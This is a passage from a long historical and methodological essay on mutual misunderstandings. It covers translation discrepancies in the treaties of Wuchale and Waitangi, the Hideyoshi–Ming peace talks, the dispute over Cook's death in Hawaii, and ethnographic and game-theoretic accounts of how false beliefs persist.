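The obligation in the Italian text of 1889 was new. An Italian draft of 1879 had given Menelik the *facoltà*, or option, of sending letters to Europe through Italian consulates, and his 1883 treaty with Antonelli kept this optional. Rubenson found that the Amharic clause of 1889 differs from the Amharic clause of 1883 only in using "he" instead of "you".

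In October 1889 the Italian prime minister, Francesco Crispi, notified the other European powers of Article 17. The General Act of Berlin of 1885 required a power that took a protectorate on the African coast to tell the others, so Crispi was in effect claiming control of Ethiopia's foreign relations. Menelik evidently did not know this. On 14 December he wrote directly to Queen Victoria, Kaiser Wilhelm II and the French president. This was a diverging case, because his letters were allowed under the Amharic text but broke the treaty under the Italian one.

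Menelik nearly discovered the difference in February 1890, when he asked Antonelli whether he was to go through Italy out of friendship or obligation. By his own later account, Antonelli answered that it was out of friendship, and that if friendship failed Menelik could do whatever he wanted. His answer kept the difference hidden for another six months.

The replies from Berlin and London revealed the discrepancy between the two texts. Wilhelm wrote in March that he had heard of Menelik's treaty with Italy, and that the Italian government would certainly consider Menelik's wishes sympathetically. Augusto Salimbeni, the Italian envoy at Menelik's court, stressed how much this letter and Victoria's had done to expose it. By August 1890, fifteen months after the signing, Menelik was arguing with Salimbeni over the two texts. He wrote to King Umberto of Italy and wanted the Italians to correct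 their version to match the Amharic.

Salimbeni first blamed Menelik's interpreter, Yosef, but Yosef answered in such detail that Salimbeni dropped the accusation and concluded that Antonelli had known that the two texts differed. In October he wrote home that he now understood how to win splendid diplomatic successes. A diplomat puts what Italy wants in the Italian text and what Menelik wants in the Amharic one, he wrote, and "those who come later will think about it."

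### What Antonelli knew

The historians Carlo Giglio and Sven Rubenson argued in the 1960s about how far Antonelli was to blame. Giglio (1964), in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli*, argues that Italy did not intend a protectorate. It wanted an advantage over the other powers by making Menelik communicate with them through Italy, and Antonelli had permission to change or drop the article. When Menelik refused to be bound to do this, the two men agreed to make it optional, and the Amharic text recorded their agreement correctly. Antonelli left the Italian draft unchanged because he gave more weight to spoken understandings than to written ones. On Giglio's account, Crispi caused the trouble by notifying the powers against Antonelli's advice.

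Rubenson blames Antonelli, who had worded the Italian draft himself and knew some Amharic. The evidence about his Amharic is good but not conclusive. His superiors assumed that he knew the language, and in 1886 he supervised the correction of wrong translations. But in 1888 Menelik kept Yosef in the room for a conversation that Antonelli had to swear to keep secret, which suggests that the two men still needed an interpreter.

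Antonelli's defence may be more damaging. In 1891, to argue that the two texts matched, he reminded Menelik that he had written the emperor's corrections into the Italian text step by step while Yosef did the same in the Amharic, until there were so many that both texts had to be copied out again. If he was this careful with the other corrections, it is hard to see why he would have relied on a spoken understanding for Article 17.

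In his reply, *Professor Giglio, Antonelli and Article XVII of the Treaty of Wichalē* (1966), Rubenson argues that Antonelli created the muddle by signing two different texts, "whether he intended to do so or not". Scovazzi's *Pietro Antonelli* (2001) is more sympathetic, and presents him as a sincere advocate of friendship with Menelik who naively thought that his diplomatic skill could contain the damage from Crispi's claim. Blair, in *The Underhand World of Colonial Translation*, proposes judging Antonelli's innocence by whether he told Menelik, once the difference was discovered, that the Amharic text held the real agreement. Antonelli did not, and blamed the Ethiopians for a mistake in translation, though he later advised Rome to accept Menelik's proposals.

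Antonelli's motive remains uncertain. But even by Giglio's account, Antonelli knew in May 1889 that Menelik had refused an obligation, and he signed an Italian text that contained one. Menelik misunderstood what Italy would claim, and Antonelli was the person best placed to correct him.

### From the discovery to Adwa

The difference would have been easy to fix. In January 1891 Menelik offered to keep Article 17 as it stood in Amharic, or to repeal it without replacing it. But Crispi had told Antonelli to settle nothing about the border until Menelik explicitly accepted Italian representation. Antonelli left Addis Ababa on 11 February without an agreement. Scovazzi thinks Italy could no longer back down because it had told the European powers about its protectorate and a correction would have exposed its whole colonial policy to ridicule.

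Menelik denounced the treaty on 27 February 1893, in letters to Umberto and other heads of state. Fighting began at the end of 1895. On 1 March 1896 his army defeated the Italians at Adwa, where 4,889 Italian soldiers and about 1,000 African troops fighting for Italy died. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's absolute independence.

The war had more than one cause, although Blair writes that "the mere 'mal-translation' of a verb" sparked it. Italy demanded a new border based on "actual possession" and told its officers to occupy as much land as they could in the meantime. Menelik complained that even his country's merchants would not dream of behaving like that. Italy was also courting his rivals in the northern region of Tigray. The two countries might still have fought over the border if the translation had been correct, but Crispi's insistence on Article 17 made a fight harder to avoid because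 it stopped the border talks.

### Kāwanatanga and sovereignty at Waitangi

On 6 February 1840, at Waitangi in northern New Zealand, Captain William Hobson signed a treaty for the British Crown with between 43 and 46 rangatira, or Māori chiefs. The missionary Henry Williams had translated the English draft into Māori, and the chiefs heard, debated and signed the Māori text, known as te Tiriti. Copies then went round the country. Over 500 Māori had signed by the end of the year, according to *Signing of te Tiriti* by the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that inquires into Māori claims against the Crown, but only 39 chiefs signed a sheet in English.

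In Article 1 of the English text, the chiefs cede sovereignty, but in the Māori text they give the Queen *kāwanatanga*, a word formed from *kāwana*, the Māori form of "governor". Māori knew this word from the New Testament, where it described Pontius Pilate, and from their dealings with the Governor of New South Wales.

The English text of Article 2 of the Treaty of Waitangi guarantees Māori the undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. The Māori text promises them *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chiefly authority. In the Waitangi Tribunal's *Translation of the te reo Māori text*, former Tribunal member Hugh Kawharu renders this as "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship" over their lands, villages and treasures. The English text also gives the Crown the exclusive right to buy Māori land, while in the Māori text the chiefs agree to sell land to the Queen at prices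 acceptable to both sides.

A chief who heard the Māori text could conclude that he would go on ruling his own people while the governor governed the settlers. An official who read the English text would think that the Queen now ruled everyone and that Māori had kept their property.

Translators had difficulty because no Māori word meant exactly "sovereignty". But the declaration of independence that northern chiefs signed in 1835 had used *rangatiratanga*, *kīngitanga* (kingship) and *mana* for authority that belonged to them alone. Williams could have used these words to make clear what the chiefs were giving up, though few would probably have signed if he had.

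### Misunderstanding or silence

*Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (Waitangi Tribunal, 2014) examines the first signings of the Treaty of Waitangi, in the Bay of Islands and the Hokianga. It concludes that the chiefs (rangatira) who signed there agreed to share power with Britain, without giving up the authority to make and enforce law over their own people and territories. Britain wanted that authority but "did not explain this to the rangatira".

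The Waitangi Tribunal does not accept that the Treaty of Waitangi was a simple misunderstanding. Its *Relevant findings from Wai 1040 Te Paparahi o Te Raki* explains that what Hobson and the missionaries said aloud was close to the Māori text, which "undermines the very notion that the two sides talked past each other." They told the chiefs that the governor would control British subjects and protect Māori. The chiefs feared that he would stand above them, but when they asked, they were assured that they would be his equals. Lord Normanby, the colonial secretary, had instructed Hobson to obtain sovereignty, but Hobson left this out of his explanations. The Tribunal holds that because Britain had drafted the treaty, it was up to Britain to make its aim absolutely clear.

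This looks like non-disclosure by Hobson and a misunderstanding by the chiefs, who believed what he told them. It does not show that he set out to deceive them. He depended on missionaries to speak to the chiefs, and he may have thought that *kāwanatanga* conveyed more than it did. Later officials who knew only the English text could honestly believe that the chiefs had ceded sovereignty. If so, their false belief came from Hobson's silence, though they had hidden nothing themselves.

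Some historians and politicians reject parts of this account. In 2014 the historian Paul Moon told the NZ Herald that the report "distorts New Zealand history". He said the Tribunal made too much of the 1835 declaration, which had no international status and which British officials had dismissed as silly. His objection is fair as to British opinion, but the Tribunal was asking what the declaration meant to the chiefs who signed it. Chris Finlayson, the minister for treaty negotiations, said there was no question that the Crown had sovereignty in New Zealand. This does not contradict the Tribunal, which drew no conclusion about how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises today.

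A historian's essay in The Spinoff's *Did Māori cede sovereignty?* (2026) agrees that the chiefs ceded nothing, but argues that Britain never asked them to. Before 1840, officials in London wanted jurisdiction only over British settlers. Lord Glenelg, an earlier colonial secretary, spoke of British law in "certain well-defined portions of the country". The essay concludes that the English and Māori texts mean much the same, and that the Tribunal exaggerates the gap between them.

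If this is right, there was hardly any misunderstanding in 1840, and the Crown broke an agreement both sides had understood. But Glenelg left office before Normanby wrote Hobson's instructions, and the Waitangi Tribunal describes a shift in British policy from minimal intervention to sovereignty over the whole country. The English wording of Article 1 also fits that later policy better. The essay's other evidence is an ordinance of 1844, which limited how far British law applied to Māori, in the hope of bringing them to "a ready obedience" in time. That could mean the Crown claimed no sovereignty over them, or that it claimed sovereignty it could not yet enforce.

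### How the treaty came before a tribunal

Māori learned gradually, as the Crown's power grew, what it thought it had acquired. Both texts of the treaty had existed from the start, so there was no single moment of discovery like Menelik's. In 1845 the Crown was at war with the northern chiefs Hōne Heke and Kawiti, though other northern Māori fought on its side. The NZ Herald, reporting on a later volume of the Tribunal's inquiry, describes extensive land loss, military action and warfare in the north during the sixty years after the signing.

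In 1975, the Treaty of Waitangi Act gave the Tribunal the task of deciding issues raised by the differences between the texts, 135 years after Hobson and the chiefs signed them. The Tribunal released the first part of its northern inquiry in 2014.

The Waitangi Tribunal (2025) released a further volume on the north on 19 December 2025, about political power in the later nineteenth and the twentieth centuries. The Tribunal found that the Crown had made itself the dominant partner and allowed only as much Māori self-government as suited it. The Māori councils the Crown set up in 1900, for example, had little real power. For decades only people who paid rates, or local property taxes, could vote in local elections, which excluded most northern Māori. Local councils later pursued unpaid rates in ways that cost Māori land. The Tribunal recommended that the Crown return all the land it owns in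 the district, pay compensation and discuss new constitutional arrangements. Te Ao Māori News' *Tribunal* notes that these recommendations are not legally binding.

### Hideyoshi and the crown of Japan

Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who had unified Japan, invaded Korea in 1592 with about 158,700 men, intending to go on and conquer China. The Ming dynasty, which ruled China and treated Korea as a tributary, sent an army to stop him. Both sides found the war expensive, and in 1593 they began to negotiate.

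Go-betweens had already hidden one difference before the war. Craig's *Visions of China, Korea, and Japan in the East Asian War 1592-1598* describes how the Sō family of Tsushima, an island that lived by trade between Korea and Japan, filtered messages between the two. Korea sent a friendly embassy, and Hideyoshi received it as tribute from a vassal. The filtering may have postponed trouble, but it did not change Hideyoshi's plan to invade.

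The main negotiators during the war were Shen Weijing for the Ming and Konishi Yukinaga, a Christian commander, for Japan. The historian Kyong-tae Kim points out that Korean officials were not told what the two men discussed, although the war was in their country. *De cómo vio Taico los embajadores de la China* (Marino and González Bolado, 2022) reconstructs the talks from Asian histories and Jesuit manuscripts. In 1593 Hideyoshi demanded an imperial princess in marriage, half of Korea, Korean hostages and renewed trade with China. The Ming court offered none of this. It required Japan to leave Korea completely and never attack it again. In return the emperor would invest Hideyoshi as "king of Japan", which would make him a vassal.

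The Ming court believed Hideyoshi wanted this title. Li, in *Late Ming and Hideyoshi's Nippon*, a study from the Chinese side, finds that the emperor granted the investiture because Japan had supposedly asked for it, but refused the trade that normally went with it. The request seems to have been forged. According to Trepanier, in *The Chinese, Japanese, and Korean Ecumene (Part III)*, diplomats on both sides knew the emperor would reject Hideyoshi's terms, so they produced a letter in Hideyoshi's name that called Japan a child of China's heavenly court and asked only for investiture.

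Historians disagree about how much the Japanese negotiators deceived anyone. Konishi's envoy to Beijing, Naitō Juan, accepted the Ming terms in December 1594. Some Japanese historians have suggested that he could not read Chinese and that the Ming court tricked him. But he later translated many Chinese works in exile in the Philippines, and several modern scholars think he was following orders from Konishi, who wanted peace and was willing to mislead his own government to get it. The Jesuits, who admired Konishi, wrote that he had honestly mistaken Hideyoshi's wishes. The two sides may also have understood the term *heqin* differently, as equality in Japan and as subordination in China. That could explain a dispute about rank, but not how the claim to half of Korea was dropped from the terms.

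A warning did reach the Ming. Li Zongcheng, the first ambassador they sent to invest Hideyoshi, fled by night from the Korean port of Pusan before crossing to Japan. According to a Korean account, he fled because he had heard that Hideyoshi did not intend to accept the investiture. The court treated his flight as a disgrace and ordered his arrest, but it promoted his deputy, Yang Fangheng, and the embassy went ahead.

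Hideyoshi received Yang and Shen at Osaka in the autumn of 1596, after an earthquake had destroyed the palace he had prepared for them. They gave him a crown, Chinese robes and the emperor's letter on a heavy sheet of gold. The next day he put on the robes, and the Chinese saluted him with great reverence because they thought he had accepted his place as a vassal. Marino and González Bolado believe that Hideyoshi, who could not read Chinese and had relied on what Konishi told him, thought the letter made him ruler of China.

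The agreement collapsed within days. In the usual account, Konishi asked the Buddhist monks who were to read the letter aloud to omit anything that would hurt Hideyoshi's pride. The monks, who disliked Konishi's Christianity, translated the letter faithfully, including the line that invested Hideyoshi as king of Japan. Hideyoshi flew into a rage, expelled the embassy and ordered a second invasion of Korea.

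But the account that the Jesuit Luís Fróis finished in Nagasaki on 28 December 1596 mentions no such reading. According to Fróis, the Chinese envoys asked Hideyoshi to dismantle his remaining forts in Korea and forgive the Koreans, and this request made him so angry that steam rose from his head. Marino and González Bolado think that Fróis left out the reading to protect Konishi, which is plausible, since Fróis treats Konishi as a hero throughout.

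Still, what Hideyoshi did next fits Fróis's version rather well. He declared that he would stay friends with the Chinese but not with the Koreans, who had sent a low-ranking envoy and no prince to thank him. That would be an odd choice of enemy if the Chinese emperor's letter had just humiliated him. Marino and González Bolado answer that he knew he could not beat China and took out his frustration on Korea, which is possible too. In either version, the settlement failed when someone told him the Chinese position directly, without Konishi to soften it.

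Shen Weijing wept as he boarded his ship and said he would be killed in China. He and Yang reported that Hideyoshi had gladly accepted the title, but news of the new invasion arrived before they did. The Ming court executed Shen, and Yang died in prison under torture. Hideyoshi mobilised about 141,500 men for the 1597 invasion of Korea, and the war ended only after he died the next year.

### Why exposure led to war or to litigation

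Menelik and Hideyoshi both learned of the difference from people who had no interest in hiding it. Wilhelm had no reason to protect Antonelli's arrangement, and the monks, if the usual account is right, were glad to damage Konishi's. No single outsider exposed the difference in New Zealand, where Māori learned what the Crown claimed by living under its rule. A public body with authority to interpret both texts came much later.

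War was still avoidable after the misunderstandings came to light. More than five years passed between Menelik's complaint and Adwa, and for much of that time Italy could have accepted either of his offers. Doing so would have hurt its prestige, because it had told the rest of Europe about its protectorate. Hideyoshi had less room to compromise, because he still wanted part of Korea and the Ming still wanted him out of it. Shen and Konishi had hidden that disagreement without narrowing it, so neither ruler had prepared to give anything up when it came out.

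Māori and the Crown fought as well, so New Zealand was not the peaceful case. The two cases differ more in what was left to argue about afterwards. Menelik won, and Italy gave up its claim. Māori lost much of their land and power, but the treaty remained, and they could hold the Crown to its promises. The Crown could hardly renounce a treaty on which it had based its own authority. Both peoples also went on living in the same country, under a government that could set up a tribunal to hear claims but was free to ignore its recommendations.

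The argument continues. In July 2026, the Tribunal found that the Cabinet had breached the treaty's principles by approving plans to repeal or weaken treaty protections in 18 laws (Bailey-McDowell, 2026, *'Prejudice': Tribunal finds reforms breach multiple Treaty principles*). It said ministers had made these decisions without adequately informing themselves of the effects on Māori.

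## How researchers establish what each side believed

Researchers can compare the two versions of the Treaty of Wuchale, but most meetings between strangers left written records from only one side. Researchers then have to infer what the other side thought from witnesses who may have misunderstood it. The best-known example is the death of Captain James Cook in Hawaii, which anthropologists have argued about for decades using mostly the same documents.

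### Cook at Kealakekua Bay

Cook, a British naval explorer on his third Pacific voyage, first reached the Hawaiian Islands in January 1778. He went north to look for a sea passage to the Atlantic, came back in November, and sailed around the island of Hawaii before anchoring in Kealakekua Bay on 17 January 1779. A huge crowd met the ships. Priests took him to the temple of Hikiau, wrapped him in red cloth and fed him in a long ceremony. When he came ashore, a priest walked ahead of him, and common people lay face down as he passed. The Hawaiians called him Lono, which the British wrote as "Orono" or "Erono". Lono was also the name of a fertility god, whose yearly festival, the Makahiki, fell at about that time.

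The priests sent the British food without asking for payment, and the island's king, Kalani'ōpu'u, exchanged gifts with Cook. The ships left on 4 February, but bad weather damaged a mast and Cook returned on 11 February to repair it. The welcome was cooler, and quarrels over thefts grew worse. On the night of 13 February, somebody took one of the ships' boats. The next morning Cook landed with armed marines to take the king hostage until the boat was returned, and a crowd killed Cook and four of the marines on the shore.

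### A god, a chief or both

Marshall Sahlins, who applied his idea of parallel encoding to this case, thinks the priests received Cook as the god Lono. During the Makahiki festival, people carried an image of Lono around the island, and the god departed when the festival ended. Cook happened to sail around the island in the festival season and leave at about the time it ended. A broken mast then brought him back when Lono should have been gone. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books explains that, on this reading, Hawaiians saw his return as a disorder in the cosmos that could lead to political upheaval. The festival ended with a victory for the king, so a god who came straight back looked like a rival. Sahlins does not think anyone planned Cook's killing.

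*Captain Cook at Hawaii* (1989) draws attention to a "singular question" that two priests asked Lieutenant James King soon after Cook's death. They had smuggled a piece of Cook's body out to the ship in defiance of the chiefs, and one of them wept. They then asked when Lono would return and what he would do to them. William Bligh, who was also on the voyage, denied that this had happened, but he hated King, and two other men confirmed it.

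The anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere, who grew up in Sri Lanka, attacked this reading in his 1992 book *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook*. *On the Practical, Pragmatic, and Political Interpretations of a Death* (Hanlon 1994) summarises Obeyesekere's argument. He holds that Europeans already had a story in which natives took a white explorer for a god, as the Aztecs supposedly did with Cortés, and that they fitted Cook into it. In his view, the Hawaiians judged their situation by practical criteria, as people do everywhere. Their king was at war with Maui and wanted Cook's help, so they made Cook a chief and gave him the title Lono. They deified him only after his death, as they did other great chiefs. Obeyesekere adds that only two of the voyage's journals describe the Hawaiians as seeing Cook as more than a man.

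*Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins* (Borofsky 1997) reviews the dispute over whether Hawaiians took Cook for a god and includes replies from both men. In it, Obeyesekere cites the historian William Hamlin, who found that nearly every Renaissance explorer claimed that some native people had thought him divine. Francis Drake said so of the Miwok of California, although he did not know their language. A sailor's report that Hawaiians worshipped Cook is therefore weak evidence, because he might have written it whatever they did. But Borofsky points out that the British did not report that anyone took Cook for a god elsewhere in Polynesia. Obeyesekere answers that only Hawaiians called him Lono and lay down in a way that looked like worship. That is a fair reply, but in making it he concedes that something the Hawaiians did prompted the story.

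The claim about the war is weaker. Valeri (1994), a specialist in Hawaiian religion, finds no evidence that King Kalani'ōpu'u asked for military help. Obeyesekere suggests that Cook recorded the request in a part of his journal that is now lost, but the other officers noted such requests on other occasions and would presumably have noted this one. Herb Kawainui Kane, a Hawaiian artist who comments in Borofsky's review, thinks a request is likely because Pacific chiefs often invited European captains to join their wars. Those invitations make a request plausible but do not show that the king made one.

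The temple ceremony is better evidence because the officers wrote down what the priests did. Valeri compares it with rites that Hawaiians described later. In the first part, Cook went through something like a ruler's dedication of a sacrifice in front of an image of the god Kū. This fits Obeyesekere's view that the Hawaiians treated Cook as a chief. In the second part, the priests fed him. The only known rite that resembles this is one in which priests consecrated the festival image of Lono by feeding the man who carried it, which fits Sahlins's view that the Hawaiians treated Cook as the god Lono. No other source describes the two parts together, so Valeri thinks the priests invented the combination for Cook. He suggests that nobody had yet settled who Cook was, and that the priests were trying to make a possible conqueror into a peaceful visitor.

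Valeri also doubts that Hawaiians would have thought a man had to be either a chief or a god. They believed that people shared in whatever their names stood for, so a chief called Lono was in some respects the god Lono. Kane says that some Catholics may regard the pope as a manifestation of Christ, but that none thinks he is Christ. Kane adds that a local man of high rank, Omeah, also had the title Lono, and that commoners lay face down for him too.

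Obeyesekere suggests that the priests asked when Lono would return because they feared Cook's vengeful ghost. Valeri replies that they would hardly have asked British officers about a ghost's movements when they had their own spirit mediums. In 1791 Hawaiians were still asking a British trader when he had last seen Cook, and how they could get Cook's support against the Spanish. American missionaries, whom some scholars blame for inventing Cook's divinity, arrived only in 1820.

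Borofsky thinks much of the dispute comes from treating "the Hawaiians" as if they had one opinion. The priests of Lono helped the British throughout, even after the killing, while the warrior chiefs pursued their own interests. The priests had most influence during Lono's festival. If so, the treatment of Cook could have changed between January and February without anyone changing their mind about him, because the people who honoured him had lost some of their authority. Obeyesekere doubts that sailors on a short and tense visit could identify such factions reliably.

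Borofsky and Hanlon both found that Obeyesekere used his sources inconsistently. According to Borofsky, Obeyesekere questions one sailor's knowledge of Hawaiian and then cites the same man as an authority. Hanlon notes that Obeyesekere rejects King's account of one event because King was not there, but elsewhere treats King's journal as a likely record of Cook's own words. Yet most of the 29 reviews that Borofsky read were favourable, and few mentioned such problems. He suspects that reviewers who did not know the documents trusted the argument because it matched current opinion. The philosopher Ian Hacking began with a bias towards Obeyesekere's side, but after checking it against the evidence, he concluded in *Aloha, aloha* that the balance of probability favours Sahlins.

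The ritual calendar seems to explain the welcome, at least as far as the priests of Lono are concerned. It is much less certain that it explains the killing. Cook was trying to carry off a king by force, and people who had never heard of Lono might have killed him for that. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether the Hawaiians would still have killed Cook that February if he had repaired his mast and left the king alone.

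### Whether Cook was playing a part

Sahlins was mainly trying to explain what the Hawaiians did, while the sociologist Isaac Reed asks what Cook knew. According to Mörike's summary, Reed argues in *Social dramas, shipwrecks, and cockfights* (2006) that Cook may have understood how the Hawaiians saw him and behaved so that they would not discover he was an ordinary man. For example, he kept away from women, unlike his crew. On this account, only the Hawaiians were mistaken about the other side. Cook would have been in the same position as Vola, who knew what her French husband would take the word "sister" to mean.

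Reed's suggestion is possible, but it is hard to test against the surviving evidence. Cook had also refused women on an earlier voyage, so his restraint in Hawaii might have been habit. He let the priests dress and feed him, but a courteous visitor who understood nothing might have done the same. A private journal entry could settle the question, but Cook left no account of what happened after his arrival at Kealakekua Bay.

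### How historians can know better than their witnesses

White's reply to Merrell raises the more general problem of how historians who depend on the colonists' records can tell what the colonists misunderstood. They can't simply ask the descendants of the people the colonists met, because epidemics, war and dispossession disrupted oral traditions. White also objects to treating modern Indians as though their culture had not changed in three centuries. And he finds it odd to suppose that a scholar could learn from fragments of a culture what people who had lived inside it could not.

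The ceremony at Hikiau suggests that a witness can describe an act accurately without understanding it. King and his shipmates did not know the rite, but they recorded that the priests fed Cook. Someone who compares their journals with Hawaiian descriptions of the Makahiki can recognise the rite.

The Hawaiian descriptions need checking too, because Hawaiians wrote them down in the nineteenth century, some after studying at a missionary school. Obeyesekere thinks the festival became standardised only about twenty years after Cook. If he is right, the later rite may not be a reliable guide to what the priests were doing in 1779. Sahlins replies that one of the writers, Kelou Kamakau, had seen the old ceremonies as an adult and had not attended the school. He also argues that American missionaries had no reason to present a British captain as a god, since they were competing with the British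 for influence. But Kane points out that the missionaries could use the story against the British. They told Hawaiian children that God had punished Cook for letting people worship him.

### Asking people in Malawi and Indonesia

Anthropologists who study living people can question both sides and return later to check what they were told. Watkins and Swidler had unusually good access to the AIDS projects in Malawi. According to the University of Texas School of Law, they and a team of 60 interviewed 2,000 villagers and 200 donors and brokers between 2004 and 2016.

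Even so, what people told them depended on the setting, as with the brokers who talked of temptresses only outside the meeting room. Mary Shawa, the senior official responsible for AIDS policy, expressed two views in one statement about the forced tests of sex workers in 2009. She said it was unjust to test the women and not their clients. She also said that sex workers had a right to make money, but not "at the expense of another person's right to life". She may have been adapting her language to human rights groups, or she may have believed both views. An interview might not have settled the question, since she could have adapted her answers to the interviewer too.

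Written requests could mislead in the same way. In 2005 village groups asked Malawi's National AIDS Commission for food for sick and elderly people, but the Commission was likely to reject such requests as "not sustainable". By 2008 the groups had learned to ask for training. One group budgeted 1,500,000 kwacha, or about $11,000, of which 1,478,040 kwacha was for training. It wanted to raise three pigs, and its proposed course on keeping them cost considerably more than the pigs. Someone who saw only the 2008 proposals might think the villagers had come to share the donors' faith in training.

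Donors hope the courses will change how people live. In Swarthmore College's *Brokered Dreams, Broken Hearts*, Watkins says that their talk of personal autonomy makes little sense in most villagers' lives. But the people who attend usually receive an allowance, about $1.90 a day for rural volunteers. An evaluation of one American-funded health project found that many government health workers refused to carry out activities for the allowance the donor had approved. The size of the allowance did not affect what a course could teach. Staff who cared only about the teaching would not have refused over it, so the refusals showed that the money mattered to them. It was probably not their only motive, since Watkins and Swidler also found that local brokers valued feeling connected to a wider world.

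Anna Tsing collected stories from participants in a campaign against logging in a Meratus village in Indonesia, and they seemed to her to describe different events. She collected the stories after the campaign had succeeded, and people often reshape a story after a success. The stories are therefore better evidence of what each group came to believe than of what it believed during the campaign.

According to Mörike, Tsing also discovered that she had misread the forest herself. She had admired it for its many species and mountain views, while the people who lived there saw family histories in it, because house posts had sprouted into trees and forest had grown back over old fields. She learned this by spending time with them. A questionnaire about nature might have missed it, because she would have written the questions from her own idea of a forest.

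### Following one project through an office

Mörike's study of a Mumbai firm gives the most detailed account of how a researcher can find her own mistake. In 2013 and 2014 she spent twelve months in three offices of a multinational company that advised clients on business decisions and employed about 800 people in the city. She had worked in information technology for more than ten years, often on software meant to make information available across an organisation, and she assumed that collaboration meant sharing as much information as possible.

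At first the firm seemed to agree with Mörike. Managers told new employees to practise "boundaryless behaviour", and had them pass a sugar cube down a line with chopsticks to show that every team member mattered. The main office had no internal walls between teams. Mörike followed employees for about three working days each, and for several weeks she noticed nothing wrong. She saw consultants sit together at one desk to write presentations, and project staff work through lists of 20 to 25 tasks, all of which involved exchanging or updating information.

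Then Mörike joined an employee she calls Naveed. It took her almost half the day to realise that he was working on a project she had already watched the consultants start. He had only a few sentences about it and did not know when the client expected the work. She wondered whether her notes were wrong. A few hours later she saw him give his own sub-teams one of the firm's customary false deadlines. She realised that teams passed on what they thought the next team needed and withheld the rest. The consultants, for example, kept a few days in reserve in case the work was late.

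Mörike first followed individual employees, and later followed individual projects from desk to desk. Each employee saw only part of a project, so she could find the gaps by comparing what different people knew about it. As a result, she often knew more than the teams officially told each other. When a consultant quietly asked her whether a project was on schedule, she knew that one of the teams had warned of a delay, but she answered vaguely that many projects were under way.

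By then Mörike was deliberately keeping the misunderstanding going. She could have told the consultant what she knew, as her own idea of collaboration required, but doing so would have disturbed the arrangement she was studying. She admits she can only speculate about what the employees thought, because she never discussed the difference with them. Her evidence is therefore much better on how the firm handled information than on whether the employees had misunderstood her.

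### Cooperation without agreement

People can also work together without agreeing and without being wrong about each other. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted animals with exact records of where they had lived, to study how environments shaped evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing wildlife. Some of the trappers who supplied the animals mostly wanted to be paid. Grinnell, Alexander and the trappers could all use the same specimens, labels and field notes.

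Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. A trapper could fill in a label correctly without an opinion about evolution, and Grinnell did not have to assume that the trapper shared his views on it.

The historian of physics Peter Galison developed a related idea, the trading zone, most fully in his 1997 book *Image and Logic*. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders can agree on how to exchange results while disagreeing about what the results mean. Galison compared this to trade between different peoples. In one of his examples, peasants in Colombia believe that a banknote secretly baptised in place of a child will return to its owner and bring more money with it. A landowner may not believe this, but the two can still agree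 on a price. People who trade regularly often develop a simplified shared language, and Galison thinks that groups of scientists do too.

Marko Monteiro and Elisabeth Keating studied a cancer research team whose members came from computer science, biomedical engineering, applied mathematics and medicine. Mörike reports that the team followed an "eyeball norm" at its weekly meetings, presenting data so that it looked plausible to everyone. The members worked together successfully without reaching a shared understanding. Mörike counts this as a working misunderstanding, but it could equally be a trading zone. A mathematician who knows that she cannot judge the medicine is not mistaken about the doctor unless she takes his nod to mean that he has checked her equations. To tell which it was, a researcher would have to find out what each member thought the others' approval meant.

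### How much smooth cooperation proves

Two groups that work together smoothly may understand each other, but they may also be mistaken about each other, have agreed to differ, or be putting on a performance. Smooth meetings are therefore only weak evidence of understanding. Suppose, for illustration, that meetings between two teams go smoothly 95 percent of the time if the teams understand each other and 90 percent of the time if they do not. Each smooth meeting then multiplies the odds that they understand each other by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the odds start out even, twenty smooth meetings raise them only to about 3 to 1. The odds rise even less if the meetings all deal with the same routine, because they are then hardly separate tests.

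One unusual observation can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a manager would give a false deadline on 1 percent of projects in a firm that shared information openly, and on 50 percent in a firm that did not. Seeing one false deadline multiplies the odds against open sharing by 50. This is roughly why one afternoon with Naveed outweighed several weeks in which everything had seemed to fit.

A knowing performance is harder to detect, because the performer may foresee a case where the two understandings diverge and do what the other side expects. Watkins and Swidler detected some of the brokers' performances by listening to the brokers speak to different audiences. In Mumbai, the consultant who asked about the project lowered his voice and said that Mörike probably shouldn't tell him. He evidently knew the rule he was asking her to break, but this didn't show how long he had known it. Mörike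 herself misunderstood the office at first and later played along, and someone watching her nod through a meeting might not have noticed the change.

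## Formal models of why false beliefs survive success

A misunderstanding can last even when nobody is hiding it. Economists have built models in which false beliefs survive even though everyone is honest, learns from experience and reasons well. In some, people never see the evidence that would correct them. In others, they see it, but none of the explanations they are willing to consider can account for it.

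### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

Game theorists usually start from Nash equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible given what the others actually do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player only has to do as well as possible given what they believe about the others, and those beliefs have to be right only about what the player observes. Pierpaolo Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine arrived at it independently in 1993.

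Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis from ETH Zürich, uses a notation that makes the two conditions easy to compare. In slightly simplified form, let *a* be an action that a player takes, *α* what the other players really do, and *μ* what the player believes they do. Let *U*(*a*, *μ*) be the average payoff that the player expects from *a*. Let *F*(*a*, *μ*) be what the player expects to observe after *a*, as a set of probabilities. Play is self-confirming if, for every player and every action that player takes, some belief *μ* satisfies both of these:

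1. *U*(*a*, *μ*) ≥ *U*(*a*′, *μ*) for every other action *a*′

2. *F*(*a*, *μ*) = *F*(*a*, *α*)

The first condition means that the player sees no better option. The second means that the player observes what they expected. In a Nash equilibrium *μ* must equal *α*, so the player is also right about what would happen after actions they never take.

The trader who brings salt every season meets both conditions. His belief that he could camp by the river without bringing salt and offend no one is false, but it concerns an action he has not taken, so the second condition does not apply to it. Formenti quotes Friedrich Hayek, who anticipated the idea in 1937 when he wrote that there may be an equilibrium "only because some people have no chance of learning about facts" that would change their plans.

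### The river and the lightning

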